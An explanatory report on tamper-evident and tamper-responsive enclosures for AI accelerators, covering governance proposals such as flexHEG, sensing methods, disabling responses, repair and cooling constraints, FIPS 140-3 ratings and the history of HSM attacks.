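# Tamper-evident and tamper-responsive enclosures for governing AI chips

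## What the enclosure must protect, and from whom

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Nvidia designs most of the accelerators now in use, usually as graphics processing units (GPUs), and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. AMD, Google, Amazon, Intel and Huawei have competing designs. Training a leading model takes thousands of accelerators. Meta, for example, used 16,000 of Nvidia's H100s for a version of its Llama 3 model (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*). A product that few companies make, and that AI developers must buy in such numbers, is easier to regulate than software that anyone can copy, so many proposals for governing AI start from the chip.

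Some proposals for governing AI chips build part of the regulation into the chip itself. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, uses the term "hardware-enabled mechanisms" for functions in data-centre AI hardware that serve a particular security or governance purpose (CNAS 2024). Four such mechanisms recur. Attestation is a statement about what the device is and what it runs, signed with a key held in the hardware, so that a regulator or treaty partner can check the signature remotely. A usage record logs the work a chip has done, such as the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. An operating licence is a signed permission that the chip's maker or a regulator renews periodically, and the chip stops working without it. A location check shows roughly where the chip is, which matters to the US government because of smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?*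 (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

Weaker versions of these functions are already common. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) notes that iPhones use on-chip checks to block unauthorised applications, that Google uses such checks to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and that some multiplayer games rely on a security chip to stop cheating. But a cheating gamer has little money or equipment, while a company or state that has bought ten thousand accelerators may have laboratories, specialists and years to work on defeating the protections.

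### What physical access undoes

Software is the easiest part to defeat. Programs that log or restrict an accelerator's work can run on the ordinary processors that manage it, and the owner can replace them. Firmware, the low-level code inside a device, is harder to replace because many devices load only firmware that carries the manufacturer's signature. Even so, Petrie and Aarne note that physical attacks can make a device without the right defences accept unsigned firmware. Attestation relies on a secret key that lets only the genuine chip produce its signature. An owner who extracts that key can sign anything, on any machine, and the regulator will receive reports with valid signatures.

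The computer industry's main answer so far is the trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor that records which software it has loaded and signs the record with a key unique to the chip. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, traces the growth of interest in TEEs to cloud computing, where customers wanted assurance from the chip itself rather than from the company operating it. TEEs hold up reasonably well against an operator with privileged access to the software, but less well against one who can attack the chip in a laboratory. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) starts from the premise that current TEEs are not secure against physical attacks, and Petrie and Aarne observed in April 2025 that Nvidia did not claim security against sophisticated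 tampering for its own version, Confidential Computing. Even a physically secure TEE could attest only to the workloads an owner chooses to run inside it, and the owner could still run others outside.

In principle, cryptography could verify some claims about a computation without special hardware. Zero-knowledge proofs let one party prove a statement about a computation without revealing the computation. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, from the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, calls these proofs "egregiously expensive" at the scale of AI. It also warns that monitoring that isn't rooted in hardware leaves an owner many cheap ways to undermine it.

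The proposals therefore depend on a secure enclosure, the physical boundary around the protected hardware, which may be as small as one chip package or as large as a building. The enclosure must keep the signing key out of the owner's reach. It must also protect any state on which a rule depends, because an owner could otherwise reset the operation counter to get unlimited operations or turn back the clock to keep a licence from expiring. The wiring needs protection too, because an intact processor that receives false measurements will sign false reports. If the accelerator holds a valuable model, the enclosure must also protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up.

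### Resistant, evident, responsive

Tamper-resistant hardware is hard to get into, like a bank vault. It only delays an attacker, who can eventually get in if nobody intervenes.

Tamper-evident hardware keeps traces of interference that an inspector can find later, so it is useful only if someone inspects it. A familiar example is the foil under the cap of a medicine bottle, which is easy to break but hard to put back.

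Tamper-responsive hardware detects interference and immediately erases secrets or disables the chip. The classic example is the IBM 4758, a hardware security module (HSM), a protected device that stores and uses cryptographic keys for customers such as banks. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes it as the leading commercial cryptographic processor of the early 2000s. A security mesh of fine, densely packed conductors surrounded its circuits, and cutting the mesh made the device erase its keys, a response called zeroization.

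A device can combine all of these. Policy papers also use "tamper-proof", which should not be taken literally. CNAS uses it to mean a housing that prevents anyone from modifying the chip without compromising its operation. This is closest to tamper-responsive.

### What the proposals demand

CNAS proposes putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip unless its firmware and, where the rules required one, its operating licence were up to date. In the near term, this would help enforce export controls, because a chip that ended up with the wrong owner would not get its next licence. CNAS considers minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and proposes strengthening protection in stages. The first stage is firmware licences on chips exported to places with a high risk of diversion. The second is tamper-evident devices,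 which CNAS thinks could be enough wherever inspectors can visit occasionally. The last is stronger protection that would make visits less necessary. CNAS acknowledges that commercial versions of the technology do not typically defend against a well-resourced attacker with physical possession of the hardware, and estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to close this gap.

*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (January 2024), a working paper by Gabriel Kulp, Daniel Gonzales, Lennart Heim and others at RAND, the American research institute, also focuses on export control. Its subtitle, as recorded on Longterm Wiki's page about the research, refers to "technical solutions to exempt items" that US rules would otherwise control. A chip with the right mechanism could then go to a buyer who could not have an ordinary one. One such mechanism is a licence of the kind already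 described. Another is the "fixed set", which lets a chip work only with a limited group of other chips, so that a buyer cannot assemble a large training cluster. The main attacker is then a foreign customer whose building American inspectors may never enter, which makes any seal hard to rely on. According to EA Crux Project, RAND's researchers describe the mechanisms as "a complement to, but not a substitute for all, export controls".

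The strictest requirement comes from a family of proposals called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. These pair the accelerator with a guarantee processor, a small auditable processor that checks how the accelerator is used, and seal both inside one enclosure. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a short memo, requires that nobody have a technically viable way around the check, even through highly sophisticated tampering, without leaving the device permanently inoperable, because punishment after the fact may be worthless if a violation leads to catastrophe. If this condition were met, the memo argues, governments could do without chip registries, location tracking and even human inspections. The memo leaves the security of the assembly chain out of scope, which is a serious omission because the enclosure would also protect a chip that somebody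 had altered before it was sealed inside.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) say in their interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, that the devices should withstand tampering by states. If the enclosure sensed an intrusion, it would wipe the secrets on both chips and permanently disable the accelerator. They are confident that such chips could be built but unsure how secure the chips would be.

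By April 2025 the requirements had loosened. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the first part of a three-part report, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) still want enclosures that resist highly motivated states, but they make permanent disablement optional and accept that early versions may have to compromise on security. The second part brings back inspections, which the memo aimed to remove, as one of the supporting measures. In it, Petrie and Aarne also concede that states can probably defeat the best enclosures now available, at a cost per device that is difficult to estimate. This is awkward because in the third part, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) see the technology's most distinctive advantages in international governance, where the attacker is a state. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for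 Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also lists robust protection against attackers up to state level among the open research problems.

Heim, who co-wrote the RAND paper, has since worked on arrangements that do not depend on the enclosure alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which he also co-wrote, proposes six largely independent layers of verification, only one of which relies on functions on the chip. A full version of any layer could verify compliance by itself, so a state that defeated the enclosure would still have to evade the other layers. For exports, Heim and Janet Egan propose a simpler alternative in a commentary on the CNAS site, *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China*. They argue that selling the chips reduces America's lead in AI for little benefit. Renting removes much of the risk of physical tampering,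 because a customer who uses a chip over a network never has physical access to it. It does not help with a treaty between states that each own their chips.

### Four adversaries

How good the enclosure has to be depends on who attacks it and how many chips they need. Petrie and Aarne work through four cases, distinguishing covert adversaries, who cheat only if they expect to escape detection, from overt adversaries, who are willing to break the rules openly.

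Domestic oversight is the mildest case. The adversary is an AI developer under national regulation, which must act covertly because it has to keep doing business in the country whose rules it breaks. It will involve few people for fear of whistleblowers. If inspections are random, the developer must either tamper in ways that are hard to detect or tamper with only a few devices, which it can plausibly report as lost. Petrie and Aarne compare this with Volkswagen's emissions fraud, which involved dozens of employees. They think even TEE-based software, with its limited physical security, may be enough here.

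When states use the devices to verify a treaty, the adversary is a state, with specialist tools and perhaps hundreds of people. The state would still cheat covertly, because cheating openly would reveal the violation to the other parties. This case is especially hard because the state may have helped design or manufacture the enclosure and left a subtle weakness in it. Petrie and Aarne admit that such weaknesses could be very difficult to rule out. They rely partly on foreign intelligence services and random inspections to limit how the state can exploit them.

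Chips used for treaty enforcement must bind a state even if it no longer wants to comply. The state may then attack the enclosures openly, with thousands of experts who can turn any weakness they find into a routine procedure. The number of chips protects the other parties, because getting around a licensing scheme might mean modifying thousands or even millions of accelerators. Whether the attack is worthwhile therefore depends on the time, equipment and failure rate per chip. The owner is also at risk, because a rival could try to plant a flaw that sabotages the accelerators.

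When the enclosure protects model weights, the owner wants it to hold, and the attacker is instead an outsider or a rogue employee. The difficulty of compromising many devices does not protect the model, because one compromised device may be enough to lose it.

### Evidence or response

Tamper evidence can be enough against a covert adversary who faces inspection. Suppose a site has 16,000 accelerators, the owner has altered 1% of them, and an inspector examines 300 at random and recognises every altered one. The inspector then has about a 5% chance of missing them all. An owner who needs many altered chips and must avoid exposure therefore has good reason not to tamper. But if the owner needs only one altered chip, the inspector will miss it about 98% of the time.

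A tamper-evident enclosure is also less drastic than one that disables the chip. It probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism. If it gives a false alarm, an inspector has to visit, whereas a false alarm in a disabling enclosure could ruin a working accelerator.

A promise about future use, by contrast, holds only if the enclosure reacts before the owner gets through. Suppose a state promises never to run a training job above a certain size, then leaves the agreement and sends the inspectors home. Other parties would learn nothing new from broken seals. The reaction must also do more than erase the signing key, because a chip without its key can no longer attest to anything but can still train models. Petrie and Aarne conclude that, for this purpose, tampering must permanently disable the accelerator.

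To prevent the theft of model weights, the enclosure must erase the keys and data before an attacker can copy them. Evidence of tampering comes too late, because nobody can recall a stolen copy, but the enclosure doesn't need to destroy the accelerator. It must also alert the owner, so that nobody puts a compromised machine back into service.

Someone has to choose the enclosure when the chips are built or fitted out, but a partner who would at worst cheat covertly that year may cheat openly before the chips wear out. Choosing an enclosure that only shows evidence of tampering therefore relies on the partner continuing to let inspectors in.

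The enclosure does not have to be perfect. Petrie and Aarne say it should make circumvention not worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances, which seems right. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a case where imperfect verification made cheating less attractive, but this precedent is less convincing, because the convention has no standing inspection system and the Soviet Union ran a very large secret weapons programme in breach of it.

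The US Chip Security Act would require exporters of advanced AI chips to use some means of detecting diversion. In mid-November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The House committee's text would accept software, location signals or periodic audits, and would not require physical tamper protection. Nvidia's representatives have privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that the company could implement the location checks, which also do not depend on a tamper-protected enclosure, but Nvidia has not confirmed this publicly. Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, makes a sound objection to the audits in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026): periodic audits need not be random,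 so an owner who knows the date can move the incriminating hardware off site before the auditors arrive.

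## Designing an enclosure for AI accelerators

### Where the wall goes

An enclosure can surround one chip, a circuit board, a server tray, a rack or a whole data centre. A small enclosure gives an attacker less surface to work on, and a breach exposes only one accelerator. But engineers have to fit it closely around each model of accelerator, which takes time. A large enclosure is quicker to deploy, especially if it follows a standard rack size, as Petrie and Aarne suggest. However, any breach or repair exposes every accelerator inside.

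In November 2026, AMD introduced chips with a boundary on the chip itself. *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) reports that AMD bonds a second, sensor-carrying piece of silicon over the entire back of the main one. The chip will not start if someone removes or tampers with this cover. AMD is aiming the chips at defence, infrastructure, networking and financial equipment. They are not the GPUs that train large models.

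Another advantage of a chip-level boundary is that the manufacturer can add it before the chip passes through many hands. Altering the logic behind it would also probably take a focused ion beam machine, a laboratory tool that edits circuits. Petrie and Aarne would still put a larger enclosure around the chip to keep such tools away.

If the enclosure surrounds only the chip, however, everything outside it is exposed, so the chip must encrypt what it sends. Petrie and Aarne make an order-of-magnitude estimate that encrypting the fast links between GPUs would take about 3% of an H100's computing power. If the memory were also outside the enclosure, encrypting its traffic would take about 11%. According to VentureBeat, Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection between the processors. This makes a small enclosure more practical.

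Other designs leave the chips unmodified and place the enclosure much further from them. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) proposes a cheap sheet-metal enclosure, with doors for maintenance, around a group of eight racks. It estimates that the parts for this and its other defences would cost less than 1% as much as the hardware inside. But the enclosure is meant to block hidden communication, and inspectors would still have to find any altered hardware.

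Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, go further and treat the data centre as the unit. Taps on its data cables would record a short fingerprint of all data entering or leaving. An auditor could later require the owner to send the matching data to a secure checking facility. Neither side has to trust the other's processors, but somebody has to watch the building to make sure no cable bypasses the taps. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also relies on guards and inspectors, who would check the wiring and installation without examining the silicon in depth.

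Existing designs for very secure data centres protect the owner's AI models from outsiders, so the owner can run the building and employ the guards. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes buildings that would protect models from the most capable states, and says that developers could build them now with proven technology. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for shielded racks and controlled entrances for a similar purpose. Under a treaty, however, the owner is the suspected attacker, so barriers that the owner's staff can open are of little use to the other parties.

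### How the enclosure senses a breach

A security mesh is a long, thin conductor that runs back and forth across the whole wall of an enclosure, with gaps too narrow for a tool to pass through. A circuit inside repeatedly measures the conductor's resistance or capacitance and compares the result with a stored reference. Cutting or bridging the conductor changes the measurement, and the circuit then triggers the enclosure's tamper response.

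It is difficult to detect small changes in a mesh inexpensively. Götte and Scheuermann (2026), in *High Fidelity Security Mesh Monitoring using Low-Cost, Embedded Time Domain Reflectometry*, send a short electrical pulse along the mesh and record the echoes. Every irregularity in the conductor reflects part of the pulse, so the pattern of echoes is a fingerprint of that mesh. Their prototype costs less than €10 in components. Its time resolution is better than 200 picoseconds, which corresponds to roughly 1.5 cm of conductor on a circuit board and is 25 times better than previous work. This precision allows the mesh to be an ordinary printed circuit board, whereas existing products use special materials and processes.

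The prototype detected every attack that Götte and Scheuermann tried, including probing the mesh and soldering onto it. This is impressive for €10, but a state with months to study the mesh would try other attacks.

A conventional mesh needs power for its whole life, including storage and shipping, so the enclosure needs a battery. A physically unclonable function (PUF) removes the need for a battery by deriving a secret key from random manufacturing variation. In an enclosure PUF, this variation could be in the electrical properties of a mesh inside the wall. When the device starts, it measures the mesh, computes the key from the result, and uses the key to decrypt its data and sign attestations. The key does not exist while the power is off. If someone drills through the wall during that time, the measurements change and the device can no longer compute the key.

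An enclosure PUF is vulnerable while the device is running. Computing the key may take seconds, according to Petrie and Aarne, while some attacks require a response within milliseconds. The key is also present in the device's circuits whenever the device uses it. The PUF therefore still needs active sensors during operation.

For the loss of the key to also disable the accelerator, the key must protect something the accelerator cannot run without, such as its firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker could unlock every device with a single readable copy of the firmware, and that one rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak one.

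Radio monitoring protects the space inside the enclosure as well as its wall. One antenna transmits inside a metal case and another receives. The signal bounces off everything in the case, so its strength at each frequency depends on the exact arrangement of the contents. The installer records this response in a trusted place, and the device keeps comparing new measurements with it. Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, write the measured response at frequency $f$ and time $t$ as

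$$H(f,t) = H_R(f) + \Delta H(f,t) + \Delta H_T(f,t) + N$$

Here $H_R$ is the original reference, $\Delta H$ is harmless drift from heat, vibration or fans, $\Delta H_T$ is the effect of tampering, and $N$ is noise. The device signals a breach when the distance between $H$ and $H_R$ exceeds a threshold. A fan can set off the alarm if the threshold is too low, and a thin probe can get in unnoticed if it is too high.

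*Anti-Tamper Radio* (2022) describes experiments in which an automated probing station pushed needles into protected cases. Under ideal conditions, the system detected a needle 0.1 mm thick after it had gone in 16 mm. Over ten days in a running server, it reliably detected needles 1 mm thick at a depth of 40 mm. Petrie and Aarne note that these tests used only metal probes.

The original system also occupied 7 GHz of radio spectrum, which could interfere with other users and break radio regulations. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues tested a narrower signal on a desktop computer, inserting a 0.3 mm needle to a depth of 20 mm at 250 positions. The system detected every insertion with the full 7 GHz but missed 77% of them with 20 MHz, even at a relatively good frequency.

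They then used a reconfigurable surface, a panel of 64 small reflectors inside the case, to change how the signal bounced. Across 50 random settings of the panel, the miss rate at the same frequency ranged from 36% to 70%. A defender who doesn't know where an attack will come can still look for a good setting by choosing one that weakens the normal signal. Changing the settings unpredictably also makes it harder for an attacker to rehearse on a copy of the case. Even so, a system that misses a third of thin needles could only be a second line of defence behind a mesh.

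### What the enclosure does next

Besides zeroization, Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to disable a chip once the sensors detect a breach. Antifuses are tiny links that start open and close permanently under high voltage. A designer could scatter thousands or millions of them through the chip and make it work only while they remained in the right pattern. Capacitors outside the chip could also release a damaging surge into it, or a reactive material could destroy it with heat.

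| Response | Speed | Retrofit to existing chips | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroization | Almost immediate if erasing a short key is enough | Possible for secrets held in added hardware | New keys and a check of the device |
| Antifuses | Depends on writing many links before power fails | No, the chip's designer must include them | The accelerator |
| Electrical overstress | Fast, if the capacitors are already charged | Yes | The accelerator and perhaps nearby parts |
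| Physical destruction | Fast once triggered | Possible in principle | The accelerator, plus a safety hazard |

*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025) tested physical destruction as a response to tampering and found that it destroyed the GPU in some arrangements but failed in others.

False alarms severely limit all the destructive options. If each enclosure gave one false alarm every 100 years, a site with 16,000 accelerators in separate enclosures would have 160 false alarms a year, or about three a week, and would lose an accelerator each time. Putting 72 accelerators in each enclosure would reduce the false alarms to about two a year, but each would destroy a whole rack, so the expected loss would be the same. A ten-day trial cannot show that a sensor is reliable enough to trigger destruction.

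An enemy could also use a disabling function. Nvidia raised this objection in August 2025, when it said publicly that its chips do not and should not have kill switches. The flexHEG response is to publish the design so that anyone can look for backdoors and check randomly chosen chips against it. Changes to the rules would need signatures from a set number of parties, such as five out of seven, so no government could impose a restriction alone. Petrie and Aarne also consider a guaranteed minimum level of performance that no later update could remove, but nobody could fix a security flaw in this fallback without the owner's cooperation.

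This is a reasonable answer to the fear that one government will switch off another's chips by changing the rules. It doesn't cover the tamper response, which has to act in milliseconds, too fast for a vote. A saboteur who learned how to trigger the sensors could disable accelerators without anyone's signature. Publishing the design may help the saboteur. Companies that make secure enclosures, by contrast, disclose little about how their protections work.

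### Spreading the lock across the chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes an alternative that relies much less on the enclosure wall. The designer would place thousands of small "security blocks" throughout the accelerator, each controlling a simple but essential operation, such as routing data between two parts of the chip.

When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero. The block generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorises use of the chip. If they approve, they sign a licence for that number. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which falls with every operation. When the allowance runs out, the block stops its part of the chip. The owner can't reuse an old licence because the next random number will be different. The block holds no secret worth stealing because it needs only a public key to check the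 signature.

To use the chip, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the surrounding circuits, and repeat the work on each additional chip. Petrie estimates that each block needs about 40,000 transistors. At that size, 10,000 blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

The numbers are less reassuring if the blocks are identical, because a flaw in one would be in all 10,000. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs, including some that use no cryptography. The signing keys are another weak point. Anyone who stole them could issue unlimited licences, and if someone destroyed every copy, the chips would stop working permanently. Petrie proposes keeping backups in different places and requiring several parties to cooperate in signing.

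The great advantage of the blocks over antifuses is that a mistake can be reversed, since a new licence restarts the chip. But the blocks only control whether the chip runs. They don't report what it has computed or protect the model weights in its memory, so a treaty that depends on attestation would still need an enclosure. They also have to be built into the chip from the start, so they can't be added to accelerators already in use.

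### Heat and repair

An enclosure for AI accelerators has to let much more heat through its wall than one for an HSM, a small device that produces modest heat. Nvidia's B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 W, so a rack of 72 would give off about 86 kW from the accelerators alone. Nvidia's newer chips produce even more heat.

The protective layer can sit between the chip and its cooler, but it must then be very thin and conduct heat very well. AMD's protective cover must meet the same requirements because the back of the chip touches the cooler in most modern packages. A larger enclosure can also contain the cooler, but air or liquid must then pass through the enclosure's wall.

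For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with a metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a probe. Radio sensors could check that the foam's shape hasn't changed. For liquid cooling, the pipes could pass through the wall behind a similar barrier. Alternatively, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop at the wall, so that no coolant would cross the boundary. This looks more secure, but repairing a leak or a failed pump in the inner loop would require opening the enclosure.

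Repair may be a bigger obstacle than heat. The best public evidence is Meta's 2024 account of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100s. The training run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, about 420 of them unexpected, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware. That is about 330 hardware faults, or roughly 0.14 per accelerator per year. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 would have about ten a year. Counting all 466 interruptions would raise this to about 14.

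Some faults can be fixed without opening the rack, because a restart clears them or they are in cables or switches outside it. The rack could also contain spare accelerators. If one fault in ten permanently disabled an accelerator, the rack would lose about one a year, and five spares would last five years on average. If every fault did so, the rack would lose 50 of its 72 accelerators in five years. Before sealing a rack, operators would have to know roughly what share of faults permanently disable an accelerator. The Llama 3 figures don't show this, because they come from older servers and count only faults that interrupted the training run.

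Spares also work better in some systems than in others. Nvidia's 72-GPU racks connect the accelerators through central switches, so the rest can keep working when one fails. Google connects its own accelerators, called TPUs, in a grid, where a failed chip blocks routes that its neighbours use.

A smaller enclosure makes repair much easier. At the hardware fault rate seen in Llama 3 training, a sealed tray of four accelerators would have a fault about once every two years, and the operator could replace the whole tray without opening it. If the enclosure must stay shut, sealing each tray looks like a better choice than sealing the whole rack, even though a tray enclosure takes longer to design.

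### Cost, schedule and prototypes

Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would accept a 1–2% increase in cost in typical circumstances, 5% if regulation required it, and 20% if political leaders strongly supported the scheme. Rack prices vary by generation and contract, but for a rack of 72 accelerators at an illustrative $3 million, these increases would be $30,000–60,000, $150,000 and $600,000. Even the lowest figure is more than $400 per accelerator, far more than the components of a mesh monitor cost. Most of the expense is likely to come from cooling, spare accelerators and hardware lost to false alarms.

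A tamper-evident enclosure is the quickest to develop. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods to data-centre accelerators would take 2–10 person-years, and they aim for deployment within one to three years. They suggest that a tamper-responsive enclosure able to withstand an openly hostile state could be a separate project, and that governments with access to classified research may be better able to judge its feasibility.

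Building the protection into the accelerators would take much longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding it to all the leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7–3.9 years. The total is 3.7–7.9 years from when manufacturers start. If they started at the end of 2026, the older chips would remain useful until some time between 2030 and 2034. The second part of the estimate assumes that the stock of computing power keeps growing at its recent rate, and slower growth would keep old chips useful for longer. An agreement before 2030 would therefore require retrofitting existing chips.

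Prototypes so far address separate parts of the problem. An early flexHEG prototype takes detailed measurements of an accelerator's power use, which helps show what the chip is doing but doesn't keep intruders out. The company TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware whose walls use sensor layers and conductive traces to detect tampering. Petrie and Aarne recommend testing promising designs under realistic data centre conditions, including maintenance, and ideally having an outside team try to break into the complete enclosure.

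## Judging how much attack an enclosure withstands

There appears to be no public test of a complete enclosure for AI accelerators against a serious attacker. Two systems for judging physical protection give some idea of what such a test would involve: a public standard for devices that hold cryptographic keys, and the US military's largely secret programme for protecting weapons.

### The public standard

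FIPS 140-3 is the US federal standard for cryptographic modules such as HSMs. NIST, the US standards agency, describes four "increasing, qualitative levels" of security across eleven areas, from software to physical protection. The physical requirements, as summarised in AMD's *Physical Security* (2024), are roughly these:

| Level | What the device must have |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components |
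| 2 | Tamper evidence, and a covering that hides the internal workings |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, zeroization if someone opens a cover or door, and resistance to probing through openings |
| 4 | Detection and response over the entire enclosure, and protection against deliberately induced faults |

Devices at levels 3 and 4 must also stay secure outside their normal operating conditions. At level 3 the maker can either build in protection or have the device tested under those conditions, but at level 4 the maker must build in protection.

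An accredited laboratory examines evidence from the maker and runs a set list of tests, which NIST adapts from an international standard. The device passes or fails each requirement. A level 4 certificate is therefore good evidence that the sensors cover the whole enclosure, but it gives no estimate of the time or money needed to get past them.

The levels are also unevenly spaced. According to *Tamper Resistance*, IBM engineers originally proposed six, and the government adopted the first three and the sixth, which became level 4. Anderson writes that experts could often attack level 3 devices easily, and that many of the better commercial products were designed to fall between levels 3 and 4. An enclosure advertised as level 3 would therefore be a poor choice against a state.

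Few devices have reached level 4. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four, sold by IBM and Private Machines, and reported no public break of any of them. IBM's 4770, a plug-in card for servers, held level 4 under the previous version of the standard, FIPS 140-2, according to NIST's *Certificate #4558*. So did the 4769, according to sec-certs' *IBM 4769-001 Enterprise PKCS#11 HSM Cryptographic Coprocessor Security Module*. Both certificates had a sunset date of 21 September 2026. The expiry doesn't make the cards easier to break, but a buyer who wants a current level 4 rating should now look for a FIPS 140-3 certificate.

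### Why the rating does not carry over

A rack of accelerators built to the design of a level 4 card would not necessarily get the same rating. Level 4 requires tamper detection over the entire enclosure, including whatever fills its openings. The card has few openings, but the rack needs large ones for power, data and cooling.

Tamper alarms are also harder to set for a rack of AI chips than for a hardware security module (HSM). Anderson lists vibration, power disturbances and electromagnetic interference as causes of false alarms in HSMs, with temperature the worst. Aircraft holds can get as cold as −40 °C, so a device that destroys its keys when frozen may arrive unusable. His team bought security modules on eBay that didn't work when they arrived. A rack adds vibration from fans and pumps, and large swings in power as training jobs start and stop.

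A certificate also applies to particular hardware and firmware. The 4769's certificate lists exact part numbers and software versions. Accelerator makers release new designs every year or two, and each new enclosure would need its own evaluation.

Even if a rack reached level 4, the rating would not show that tampering disables the accelerators. The standard is designed to protect secrets, so a device can meet it by erasing its keys. A laboratory would have to test separately whether tampering permanently disables the accelerators.

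### What happened to the IBM 4758

The IBM 4758 was the first commercial product to reach the top level of the standard, then called FIPS 140-1. In 2001 two Cambridge researchers, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton, extracted a secret key from one without breaching its enclosure.

The flaw was in CCA, the IBM software that banks ran on the card. The University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* confirms that only cards running CCA were vulnerable. The attackers needed access to the computer that sent the card its commands, as a bank's own programmer might have. They did not cut the mesh, so the sensors had nothing to detect. In *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys*, Clayton and Bond describe collecting the data in one ten-minute session, then recovering the key in a few days with a circuit board that cost about $1,000, compared with about $4,000 for the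 card.

The certificate didn't cover the flaw either, because IBM had submitted only the hardware and start-up software for validation, not the applications that customers would run on top. IBM later fixed CCA. Writing from IBM, Arnold (2002) said in *Re: Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* that nobody had reported a real attack by this method.

Petrie and Aarne mention in a footnote that an older IBM coprocessor "was broken". If they mean the 4758, the footnote is misleading in a report about enclosures, because Anderson, whose group spent five years looking for weaknesses in it, says they "never figured out how to attack" its hardware. That is encouraging, though a university group has far fewer resources than a state.

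Other attacks on expensive HSMs followed the same pattern. In 2019, two researchers used a software flaw to extract all the secrets from a Gemalto module. Weaker physical barriers have a worse record. In 2018, the Cambridge researcher Sergei Skorobogatov reached the live chip inside a Vasco Digipass 270, a battery-powered security token, despite the sensing wires around it.

Anderson traces many of CCA's flaws to compatibility with older equipment, and says that new payment features required by Visa sometimes introduced weaknesses into every bank's modules at once. This history is a warning for flexHEG in particular, because a guarantee processor is meant to accept new rules for years after the enclosure is sealed. Each update could introduce a similar flaw, and a software flaw could open every chip without anyone touching an enclosure.

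### The military approach

Since 1999, the US Department of Defense has required its weapons programmes to consider physical protection. Its directive *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015, last amended in 2020) defines anti-tamper as engineering "intended to prevent or delay exploitation" of critical program information. Critical program information is roughly the technology whose loss would weaken a weapon or the advantage it gives the United States.

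Each programme first identifies its critical information. The programme manager and then a more senior official must approve the list, according to DAU's *Critical Program Information Risk Assessment*, guidance from the Pentagon's training university. The programme chooses protection based on how much damage a compromise would do and how exposed the system will be. *Program Protection Plan Evaluation Criteria* calls for an anti-tamper concept at the first major approval stage, an initial plan before the preliminary design review and a final plan before the critical design review. Evaluators from outside the programme then check the protection. The Air Force, which leads anti-tamper work for the whole Defense Department, confirms that a system meets the requirements before export.

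This is a better starting point for AI chips than a single ladder of levels, because it takes exposure into account. An accelerator in a rival state's data centre is about as exposed as hardware can be, since the attackers have as much time as they want and thousands of identical copies to practise on.

*Defense Acquisitions* (2004), a GAO report by Congress's auditors, found that programmes could not agree on which technologies were critical. One manager listed 400, which an intelligence agency cut to about 50. In another case, two military services used the same technology but only one protected it at first, so an enemy could have learned its secrets from the unprotected version.

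Protection was also expensive. One programme estimated that it added $31 million, or 10%, to total unit cost, and another needed an extra $56 million, a 10% budget increase. A third estimated that protecting two technologies would cost $87 million, half of it for testing, and might take five years. These are old figures for weapons, but 10% is well above the 1–2% that Petrie and Aarne guess AI developers would normally accept.

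Adding protection late caused the most trouble. One programme applied a general-purpose protective coating that made its system malfunction. It asked a national laboratory for help, but the laboratory's solution melted key components. The contractor eventually developed a coating that worked. Another programme could not get the protection it needed in time, so American personnel had to guard the equipment in a locked room while it was abroad. Anyone retrofitting enclosures to accelerators should expect similar problems, especially where a coating sits between the chip and its cooler.

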